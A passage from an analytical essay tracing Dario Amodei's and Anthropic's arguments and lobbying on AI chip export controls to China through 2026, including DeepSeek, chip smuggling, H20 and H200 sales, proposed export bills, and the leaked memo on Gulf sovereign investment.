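DeepSeek's success is also hard to reconcile with the op-ed. In early January Amodei had cited a Chinese executive's complaint about the embargo as evidence that the controls worked. Three weeks later he wrote that DeepSeek's resources had not been substantially more limited than those of American companies, and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. These views are consistent if the controls matter mostly at larger scale, and he did expect the gap in chips to grow greatly with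 the next generation of clusters. But in that case, DeepSeek's record up to that point was little evidence of whether the controls would work.

Amodei added that he did not regard DeepSeek itself as an adversary. Its researchers seemed to him smart, curious people who wanted to make useful technology, but they answered to an authoritarian government that had violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad. He took no position on reports that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of Western ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek of doing this.

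In a footnote, Amodei wrote that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life. He said that everyone should have those benefits and that the aim was only to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance. This position is more generous than the entente strategy, which attached political conditions to the benefits.

### How many chips smugglers could move

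DeepSeek reportedly had a mixture of Nvidia H100, H800 and H20 chips. Amodei thought the H100s must have been smuggled, since Washington had banned their export to China from the start. Nvidia could legally sell the H800, which had slower chip-to-chip communication, until October 2023. The H20 was still legal, though Amodei wanted it banned. He took this mixture as evidence that the controls were working, because without them DeepSeek would have bought only H100s.

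He argued that smuggling could not grow to the scale that mattered. People can hide $1 billion of trade, he wrote, but it is hard to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He added that a million chips might be difficult to move physically. His figures for DeepSeek imply a price of about $20,000 a chip, so a million would cost about $20 billion.

Later evidence shows that he was right to expect a limit but probably set it too low. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because the data is poor. The researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips (CNAS, 2025). The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s,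 but the researchers thought these claims were probably unreliable. A month later Wu and Olcott (2025), in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to show that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months.

In what the prosecutor called the first conviction for diverting AI chips, a Houston-area man admitted smuggling $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. He ordered them through a shell company and lied on the shipping documents, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

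Federal prosecutors in New York brought a much larger case in March 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, claiming to be the final user, and that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors. Surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the dummies.

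The defendants included Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and Willy Sun, whom prosecutors called a "fixer". Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw denied the charges, and the third defendant had not appeared in court. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, said its current senior leaders had known nothing of the scheme.

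The intermediary bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the only figure prosecutors gave for servers that went to China was at least $510 million, for a few weeks in April and May 2025. Even if all the servers reached China, they would contain about 125,000 chips at the price Amodei's figures imply. One scheme of this size does not refute him, but nobody knows how many others went undetected.

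*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates with 90 percent confidence that computing power equal to that of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, was about a third of all the computing power in China. At $20,000 each, 660,000 H100s would cost about $13 billion, more than the $10 billion that Amodei thought hard to hide. The real sum may be lower, since newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. The smugglers also had several years to move the goods.

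Only the upper part of Epoch's range exceeds a million, so smuggling alone has probably not given China the millions of chips that Amodei had in mind. But if 660,000 is a third of the total, China had about two million H100-equivalents from all sources by the end of 2025. Amodei seems to have thought that a single developer would need millions of chips, because he expected several American companies to have that many each. By that measure China still fell short, since its companies had to share the two million.

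### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* summarised a Financial Times report that both companies were training their latest language models partly in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and other countries. Non-Chinese operators bought Nvidia's chips legally and rented out time on them. The shift sped up after Washington tightened controls on the H20 chip in April 2025. DeepSeek was an exception because it had accumulated enough Nvidia chips in China before the latest bans.

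This was legal. Export rules covered where the chips went, and the Commerce Department had advised that they did not cover providing computing power as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) noted. The Biden administration's diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, would have restricted the practice, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took full effect.

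Amodei had identified part of this problem early, in his op-ed with Pottinger, which mentioned shell companies as a way of using chips abroad. He did not return to the subject in his essay three weeks later. When Schneider asked about Chinese companies that rent from American cloud providers, Amodei said this concerned him less immediately, because a company that owns chips can train one model after another, whereas the United States can instantly cut off a company that rents them. He added that the government would eventually need to stop the practice, at least on a large scale.

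His distinction between owning and renting is sound, but a company that rents chips keeps any model it has already trained, and the power to cut off access is of little use if nobody uses it. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, expected remote access to make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. In the summer of 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 that July, which many saw as a major step towards closing the gap with Anthropic and OpenAI.

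In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule limiting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply these chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s, or 1.5 percent of the number of chips DeepSeek reportedly had in January 2025. Exporters also need licences for most sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Chinese companies can still lease data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*.

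In early 2025, Amodei was more accurate in the op-ed he wrote with Pottinger than in the essay. In the op-ed, they had asked for conditions on data centres abroad, where Chinese developers found much of their additional capacity.

### Criticism at the time, and the ChinaTalk interview

After a LessWrong member posted *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* there, readers questioned the essay's technical account. One pointed to R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The team behind ARC-AGI, a benchmark that tests reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. The reader wondered whether the large labs already knew that this method would work, or whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down. His essay does not mention R1-Zero, so his assessment that R1 was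 of little engineering interest is incomplete.

Another reader did not understand how frontier models could cost only $10 million to $100 million if the market expected Nvidia to earn trillions. Amodei distinguished the cost of one training run from a company's total spending, which partly explains the gap. Labs also use chips for research and to run models for customers, and he expected the cost of a single model to rise into the billions.

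Others objected to the essay's politics. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up the choice as "all powerful American-owned AI as opposed to all powerful Chinese-owned AI". The summary is unkind but has some basis, because Amodei asks which country will have powerful AI and says almost nothing about who inside the United States would control it. He also does not discuss how Anthropic would gain commercially if a competitor had fewer chips.

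Schneider also objected that people concerned with AI safety, including Amodei, had warned for years against a race, and that Amodei now seemed to be urging America to win one. Amodei replied that a close race was the most dangerous kind, because neither side could risk slowing down. If America were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. It could gain the lead by going faster or by holding China back, and holding China back would leave more time for care. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

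The plan revived the "breathing room" argument from his 2023 Senate testimony and applied it to China by name for the first time. The DeepSeek essay does not make that argument. It discusses a lead only as something that determines who becomes dominant.

He also explained why he did not expect a race to the top with China. American companies follow a good example partly because they fear legislators will step in, he said, and no such authority governs both the United States and China. He thought America should still try to cooperate, and guessed that agreements might make things 10 percent safer. As he understood it, China had shown little interest when American officials raised AI safety. He thought only truly convincing evidence that AI threatened civilization would persuade both governments to pause, and he told those who wanted a pause to make finding it their first task.

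When Schneider asked what Chinese researchers in the West should make of all this, Amodei said that he was concerned about authoritarian government, not Chinese people. He said he would have held a completely different view if China had liberalised over the previous 10 or 15 years. He hoped first that DeepSeek's engineers would come to work in America, for Anthropic or another company, and second that they would take the risks of AI seriously. He said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other model Anthropic had tested for information about biological weapons, because it refused nothing. He did not think that the models of the time were dangerous in this way.

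In the interview, he was more specific about how China could share in the benefits. American companies would keep the models on their own servers and rent out access for work such as drug development and energy production, while blocking requests about nuclear weapons or finding submarines. But China would then depend on companies that could withdraw the service at any time, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept that if it had any way to build such models itself.

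Amodei told Schneider that a lead of more than two years was not feasible. This is hard to reconcile with the "commanding and long-lasting lead" that his essay described as a possible result of the unipolar world. If two years is the most that America can hope for, China will eventually get powerful AI too, and the controls can only affect the conditions under which that happens. He seemed to accept this. He said the plan was to negotiate some form of international governance from a position of strength, and he doubted that trying to crush America's adversaries would work.

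## 2025–2026: lobbying for tighter chip export rules

When Amodei published his essay on DeepSeek in January 2025, the new Trump administration had not yet settled its policy on chips. It soon asked companies what an AI Action Plan should contain. Anthropic (2025) replied on March 6 with proposals to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance and leadership" in AI. Trump had already used the word "dominance" in his own executive order on AI, so Anthropic's use of it is weak evidence that the company's views had changed. Its detailed requests are better evidence. For most of the next two years, the government did the opposite of what Anthropic had requested.

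### The submissions of March and April 2025

Several of the requests concerned the Biden administration's diffusion rule. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule replaced simple restrictions on China and a few other countries with a system governing who could import advanced chips, how many, and under what security conditions. The rule had three tiers. About 18 close allies could import chips almost freely, most other countries could import limited quantities, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes could import none.

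In its March submission, Anthropic asked the government to restrict the H20, the chip Nvidia was still selling to China. The company warned that the H20 "can be used to train and run powerful models", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). Anthropic also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Those governments would have to align their export rules with America's, act against smugglers and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

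Anthropic also asked the government to consider lowering the threshold below which small chip orders needed no licence. Under the diffusion rule, a buyer in the middle tier could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the country's limit. Anthropic put the value of such an order at about $40 million. A smuggler with about thirty shell companies could have used the exemption to collect 50,000 chips in a year, as many as DeepSeek reportedly owned. Anthropic also requested more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

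Anthropic repeated much of this in its formal comment on the diffusion rule, and summarised the comment on April 30 in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). According to McKay's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls*, the company wrote that it "strongly supports" the rule and proposed three refinements. Two were the lower threshold and the enforcement money. The third would have loosened the rule for some countries by letting middle-tier states with secure data centres obtain more chips through agreements with Washington. Anthropic wanted any change to make the rule more effective at limiting China's access, and said that Chinese companies were stockpiling chips before the rule took effect on May 15.

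When Anthropic made its March submission, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) contrasted the company's position with that of Microsoft and Nvidia, which wanted looser rules. Anthropic's April comment mentioned smugglers who hid chips in false baby bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" about large, heavy and sensitive equipment, and said that America could not win in AI by manipulating regulators. In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips to China.

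Nvidia was right that smuggling chips with lobsters was a poor example of how anyone would move a server, but Anthropic was closer to the truth on the main question of whether chips were being smuggled into China. On December 1, 2026, Huang conceded to members of Congress that some of Nvidia's chips had ended up there (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

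Anthropic quickly lost the argument over the diffusion rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the export limits that the US government set in October 2023. According to Nvidia's specifications, it performs up to 148 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision commonly used for training, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. A company training a model on H20s would therefore need almost seven times as many chips as one using H100s.

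The gap is much smaller when a company runs a finished model. For each word or part of a word it produces, the chip must read a large part of the model from memory, so memory speed often limits the chip more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 has more memory than the standard H100 and reads it slightly faster. Reasoning models such as R1 write thousands of words before they answer, and reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of attempts. This made the H20 more useful after the government had set its limits, which were based mainly on arithmetic speed.

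In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped the sales. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the chip.

The Action Plan appeared between these two decisions. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed most of the plan but called strict export controls a crucial next step. The company urged the administration to keep the H20 restricted, arguing that the chip would relieve China's shortage of computing power just as a new phase of competition was starting. It also predicted that selling American chips would not persuade the Chinese Communist Party to give up on making its own.

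### The H200 and the comparison with North Korea

The H200 is a much stronger chip. It matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has 141 gigabytes of faster memory, compared with the H100's 80. Nvidia has since introduced two generations of more powerful chips, Blackwell and Rubin, which it is not allowed to sell to China.

On December 2, 2025, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a Senate subcommittee that Chinese labs were short of compute and were making up for it partly by distilling American models (Chhabra, 2025). Six days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

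The Commerce Department published the rule in mid-January. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but now it judged each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, or take production capacity away from those customers. Buyers had to pass compliance checks, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The chips also incurred a 25 percent tariff as they passed through the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said sales under these conditions would strengthen America's technology ecosystem.

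At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Amodei called the decision "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings. He was responding to the economic argument, made by supporters of the sales, that America wins when other countries build on its chips. His point was that a seller's market share doesn't matter if the product is dangerous enough.

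He gave his reasons there and again a few days later in *The Adolescence of Technology*. They were largely the same as in his DeepSeek essay. He expected powerful AI to arrive before China could make enough advanced chips for itself.

The Newsmax opinion piece *Trump Knows Confidence, Not Panic Will Win AI Race* (2026) replied that "chips are not bombs" but tools of economic scale and influence. The objection has some merit, since a nuclear weapon has one use, while Chinese companies would use most H200s for shopping, advertising and office software. But the same chips can train a model for the military, and a seller has little control over them after delivery. The comparison with nuclear weapons depends most on Amodei's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. If it is much further off than he expects, today's H200s will be obsolete by then, and the effect of the sales on each country's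 chip industry will matter more.

### How many H200s reached China

In the latest official account, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, 2026, that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", but gave no number, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reported that Kessler's "very small quantity" covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

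The Commerce Department had approved far more chips for sale. Licensing records released by the committee in November showed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026. The department approved 879,000, including both Nvidia's H200 and a comparable chip from its competitor AMD. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that 150,000 of these were approved for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31 percent of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military.

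Later figures from other sources are hard to reconcile. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the three months to October 25. At $20,000 each, the price implied by Amodei's figures for DeepSeek, that would be about 120,000 chips. But Reuters reported in November that around 600,000 H200s, which would cost $12 billion at the same price, were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to import them. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

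Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping H200 chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

By late 2026, the H200 decision had helped China much less than Amodei had feared, but mainly because the Chinese government held the chips back. The approvals were large enough to matter. In an October interview for ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria estimated that China's stock of domestically designed chips was equivalent to roughly one million H100s, that Chinese companies could access almost another million through data centres abroad, and that the United States had more than thirty million.

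The United States has a lead of about 11 to 1 if the count includes Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips and leaves out older chips that Nvidia sold legally. If all 879,000 approved chips had reached Chinese companies, the lead would have fallen to between 8 and 9 to 1. With all 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, it would have fallen to about 5 to 1. These figures are rough, and Zakaria himself called everyone's numbers hazy.

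### Whether controls help Huawei

Huang has argued for years that if Nvidia cannot sell to China, Huawei will have the market to itself, earn money, improve its chips and eventually sell them around the world. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to about half. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) notes his estimate that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. An American chipmaker that loses that revenue has less to spend on its next design.

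David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made a similar case for the H200. He wanted to sell China chips that were good but not the best, so that Nvidia would take customers from Huawei. In this view, programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, and a country that builds its data centres on Huawei's chips may later adopt Chinese models and services.

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman feared that chip controls would hurt the American chip industry as earlier export rules had hurt satellite makers. In 1998 he voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls, and the American industry lost business. On chips, he cited Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI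 chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

Huawei's growth is evidence that China is building an alternative, and Amodei's remark in January 2025 that there were no noteworthy clusters of Huawei chips outside China now seems less reassuring. But the growth doesn't show that the controls caused it. Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before the first American controls of October 2022. When Washington offered H200s, Beijing kept most of them out. Within days of Trump's announcement, Sacks acknowledged that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. Anthropic had predicted this in July 2025. A government determined to give Huawei a protected market can do so whether or not Nvidia has permission to sell.

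Huawei's chips are also generally weaker than the H200, so comparing the number of chips is a poor way to compare computing power. Even counted one for one, the 879,000 approved chips equalled about nine months of Huawei's shipments at the rate of early 2026. Sales on that scale would have taken customers from Huawei, as Huang and Sacks hoped, but they would also have given Chinese AI developers far more computing power in the meantime. Anthropic cares mostly about that added computing power because it expects the next few years to be decisive.

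Access to chipmaking machines may limit Chinese production more than a lack of customers does. Nick Brown, co-founder of the think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft, told ChinaTalk that China imported roughly 90 immersion lithography systems a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two thirds of ASML's exports of them. These chip-printing machines are a generation older than the ones ASML is not allowed to sell to China, but Chinese factories can use them to make AI chips. Brown thought China could approach or match American AI chip production within a decade if imports continued at this rate.

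Brown wants to ban the exports, so he has reason to stress how much they matter. If he is right, Huang's argument is weaker. The United States has restricted the finished chips while its allies sell China many of the machines to make them, which is close to the worst combination for slowing Huawei down. Controls on the machines could also turn out differently from the satellite case, because satellite buyers could turn to European manufacturers, but China has no second supplier of lithography machines as good as ASML's.

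### Anthropic's interests and Nvidia's investment

Nvidia and its allies have also questioned Anthropic's motives. In June 2025, Huang said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie and said he had never claimed it. In October, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was mostly objecting to its support for state AI laws. He was still attacking Amodei over regulation in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*).

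The Newsmax writer applied the charge to chips. If Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, worldwide demand falls, and the remaining customers, including Anthropic, may find the chips cheaper and easier to get. Anthropic also competes with Chinese model developers, who would have less computing power.

Both benefits are plausible, and Anthropic would gain from the controls even if China posed no danger. The January rule reduced the first benefit, at least on paper, because it barred exports that took capacity from American buyers. But Amodei asked the Senate to secure the chip supply chain in July 2023, when no Chinese company was a serious competitor to Anthropic. His commercial interest can help explain how hard the company has lobbied since then, but it is a poor explanation of where the position came from.

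Anthropic's relationship with Nvidia complicates the charge further. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips, and could contract for more, up to one gigawatt. Anthropic and Nvidia engineers would also work together to make Claude run better on Nvidia's hardware and to adapt future Nvidia chips to Anthropic's needs.

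The sums are upper limits, and the companies announced no condition about export policy. Nvidia would earn back much of its money through the chips in Microsoft's data centres, so the deal resembled a discount for a large customer as much as an investment in Anthropic. Two months later, Amodei compared selling Nvidia's chips to China with arming North Korea. Criticising an investor whose chips are in short supply carries some risk, so his remark is modest evidence that he believes what he says about China.

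### The three bills

Anthropic's side had also lost in Congress. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before anyone could sell them to China. Nvidia led the lobbying against it with the White House's support, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei asked Congress to put three export bills into the next one. He made the request in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay mostly about slowing AI development at home. All three bills had sponsors from both parties, and OpenAI supported them too, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

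According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the defence bill's version of the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, which the Commerce Department had begun to do by regulation that November. An earlier House version gave Congress 30 days to review, and possibly block, each licence for advanced chips, as it can with arms sales.

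The 18-month ban would not cover the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell. Trump had already said he opposed selling Blackwells to China, so this part of the bill would mostly turn his current policy into law. It would stop him from offering Blackwell sales as a concession in negotiations, but it would not by itself reverse the decision Amodei condemned at Davos.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad, either by location or through inventory checks. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible. The week Amodei published his essay, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use software that can report where its processors are. Tracking might have exposed warehouses of dummy servers like the one prosecutors described in the Super Micro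 case. It could also help confirm or refute reports that Chinese developers use banned chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* described a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggested they were trained on Blackwell chips.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan. If those countries did not restrict their own sales, the administration would have to impose controls on their companies. An earlier draft would have banned ASML and others from servicing restricted machines in China. Lawmakers softened that provision while negotiating the bill, so the companies would instead need American permission.

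Of the three, this bill best answers Huang, because it would limit Huawei's ability to fill the gap that Nvidia leaves. It also depends most on other governments. The newsletter writer amuse argued in *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* that fixed deadlines would weaken Trump's negotiating position, and that flexible pressure on the Dutch had worked before. In Trump's first term, American officials persuaded the Dutch to block ASML from shipping its most advanced type of machine to a Chinese customer. The Dutch government and the European Union objected to the bill, and the Dutch prime minister planned to raise it with Trump in mid-December. ASML expected China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026.

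Anthropic can take only limited credit for the bills' progress. Concern about chip smuggling also built support for tighter controls. American officials investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, had helped Chinese companies get around export rules.

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to include the three measures in the defence bill. People who spoke to Eastland said he was the last lawmaker whose consent the measures needed. Both chambers still had to pass the final bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the White House could still ask for changes.

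## July 2025: the leaked memo on Gulf investment

While Anthropic was asking Washington to keep advanced chips from authoritarian governments, Amodei told his staff that the company would seek investment from two such governments, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Both countries are monarchies with very large sovereign wealth funds, which invest the state's money. He announced the plan on the workplace chat service Slack on Sunday, July 20, 2025 (Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*). Kylie Robison of WIRED magazine obtained the message and quoted it at length the next day in *Leaked Memo* (2025). Anthropic's later funding rounds followed the plan closely, so there is little reason to doubt that the message was genuine.

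### What Amodei told his staff

Amodei's main argument was that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in capital, and that a company trying to stay at the frontier would benefit greatly from access to it and find staying there substantially harder without it. Anthropic put its revenue that August at just over $5 billion a year, so $100 billion was almost twenty years of revenue at that rate.

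He also thought other companies had left Anthropic little choice. Anthropic had argued against large data centres in the Middle East because companies would gain a lot by getting "deeper and deeper in bed" with the region's governments, and no central authority would stop them. He called this a race to the bottom. The argument had failed, and Anthropic now faced the same pressure on its own, at what he called a significant disadvantage. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, quotes his conclusion that the company had to make up some of that disadvantage "while remaining less objectionable".

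Amodei acknowledged that the investment would enrich "dictators". He called this a real downside and said he was not thrilled about it. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also worried that investors would gain influence over Anthropic, and he expected bad press.

To limit the Gulf funds' influence, Amodei wanted their investments to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial". The funds would get shares and any profit on them, but no data centres and no leverage over Anthropic. According to WIRED, he opposed both large training clusters in the Middle East and sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China on the grounds that authoritarian governments that controlled AI hardware could use it to gain military dominance or put pressure on democracies.

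Amodei was also willing to sell Claude in the region. Tangermann's *So Much for Ethical AI* quotes him calling this a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its acceptable use rules.

### The Saudi refusal and the FTX shares

Kurko called the plan an about-face because Anthropic had turned down Saudi money in 2024, but the earlier record is more mixed. The refusal concerned Anthropic shares that FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had bought for $500 million before it went bankrupt. FTX's administrators were selling the shares to repay customers. Anthropic's founders were not running the sale, but they had the right to reject buyers, and they ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, which cited CNBC.

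The founders' reported reasons for excluding Saudi Arabia included its relations with China, its human rights record and the 2018 killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake* added that the founders had not tried to exclude other countries, and that Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, was still a potential buyer.

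In March 2024 FTX agreed to sell about two thirds of its stake in Anthropic for $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* linked the company to Mubadala. Data Center Dynamics reported that it bought 16,664,167 shares for $500 million, as much as FTX had paid for its whole stake. FTX had held about 8 percent of Anthropic, so Abu Dhabi obtained roughly 3 percent.

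So the government of Abu Dhabi was already a shareholder sixteen months before Amodei wrote to his staff, and the founders had evidently not used their right to prevent this. Amodei's plan for the UAE and Qatar did not reverse the decision on Saudi Arabia. Semafor later reported in *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic had at first ruled out the region's money, a broader refusal than the one CNBC reported.

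The $500 million from Abu Dhabi had gone to FTX and its creditors, not to Anthropic. The change in July 2025 was that Anthropic itself would raise new money from Gulf governments and might come to depend on them for more.

### Which competitors he meant

Amodei was almost certainly thinking of American competitors, though he named none in the passages WIRED quoted. He wrote that the other companies typically seemed to think it was fine to run their largest training jobs, at 5 gigawatts, in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. That describes the American labs of the time. In May 2025, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had joined Trump on his tour of the Gulf, and Kurko noted that Anthropic was left out. An Emirati state investor was backing Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project. OpenAI was also working with the Emirati company G42 on a cluster in Abu Dhabi.

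The memo described China as a country that should not get chips. Rivalry with China therefore helped determine what Anthropic would refuse to provide, but Anthropic wanted the Gulf money because of its commercial rivals.

Anthropic's public case about autocracies doesn't easily explain why Anthropic itself had to stay at the frontier. In the DeepSeek essay and the lobbying that followed, the main goal was for America and its allies to stay ahead of China. If Anthropic had refused Gulf money and fallen behind, OpenAI could have taken the money instead, and America might have kept the same lead.

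Amodei's argument depends on the older premise from *Core views on AI safety* that it is better to have a careful company among those building the most advanced models, though he may have thought his staff did not need to hear it again. So competition with American companies still decided one of Anthropic's most disputed choices six months after he named China as the country to keep behind.

The message is also evidence against a simple version of the "race to the top". Anthropic had set a stricter standard on Gulf data centres, and according to Amodei the other companies did not follow it. In his ChinaTalk interview earlier in 2025, he had said that American companies follow a good example partly because they fear legislators. In this case, pressure from Washington favoured deals with the Gulf, since Trump was promoting them and had dropped the diffusion rule's limits on the chips the region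 could import.

### The funding rounds that followed

Soon after the leak, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was in talks with the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund. According to Verdict's summary of the report, the round was expected to raise up to $5 billion. Anthropic raised $13 billion that September and named QIA as a significant investor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital the company had previously ignored.

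The Emirati investor in the later rounds was MGX, which Mubadala and G42 set up in 2024 to invest in AI.

| Date | Funding | Total raised | Value of Anthropic | Gulf investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX (a co-leader), QIA |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, QIA |
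| November 2026 | Stock market listing | $81.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion | MGX |

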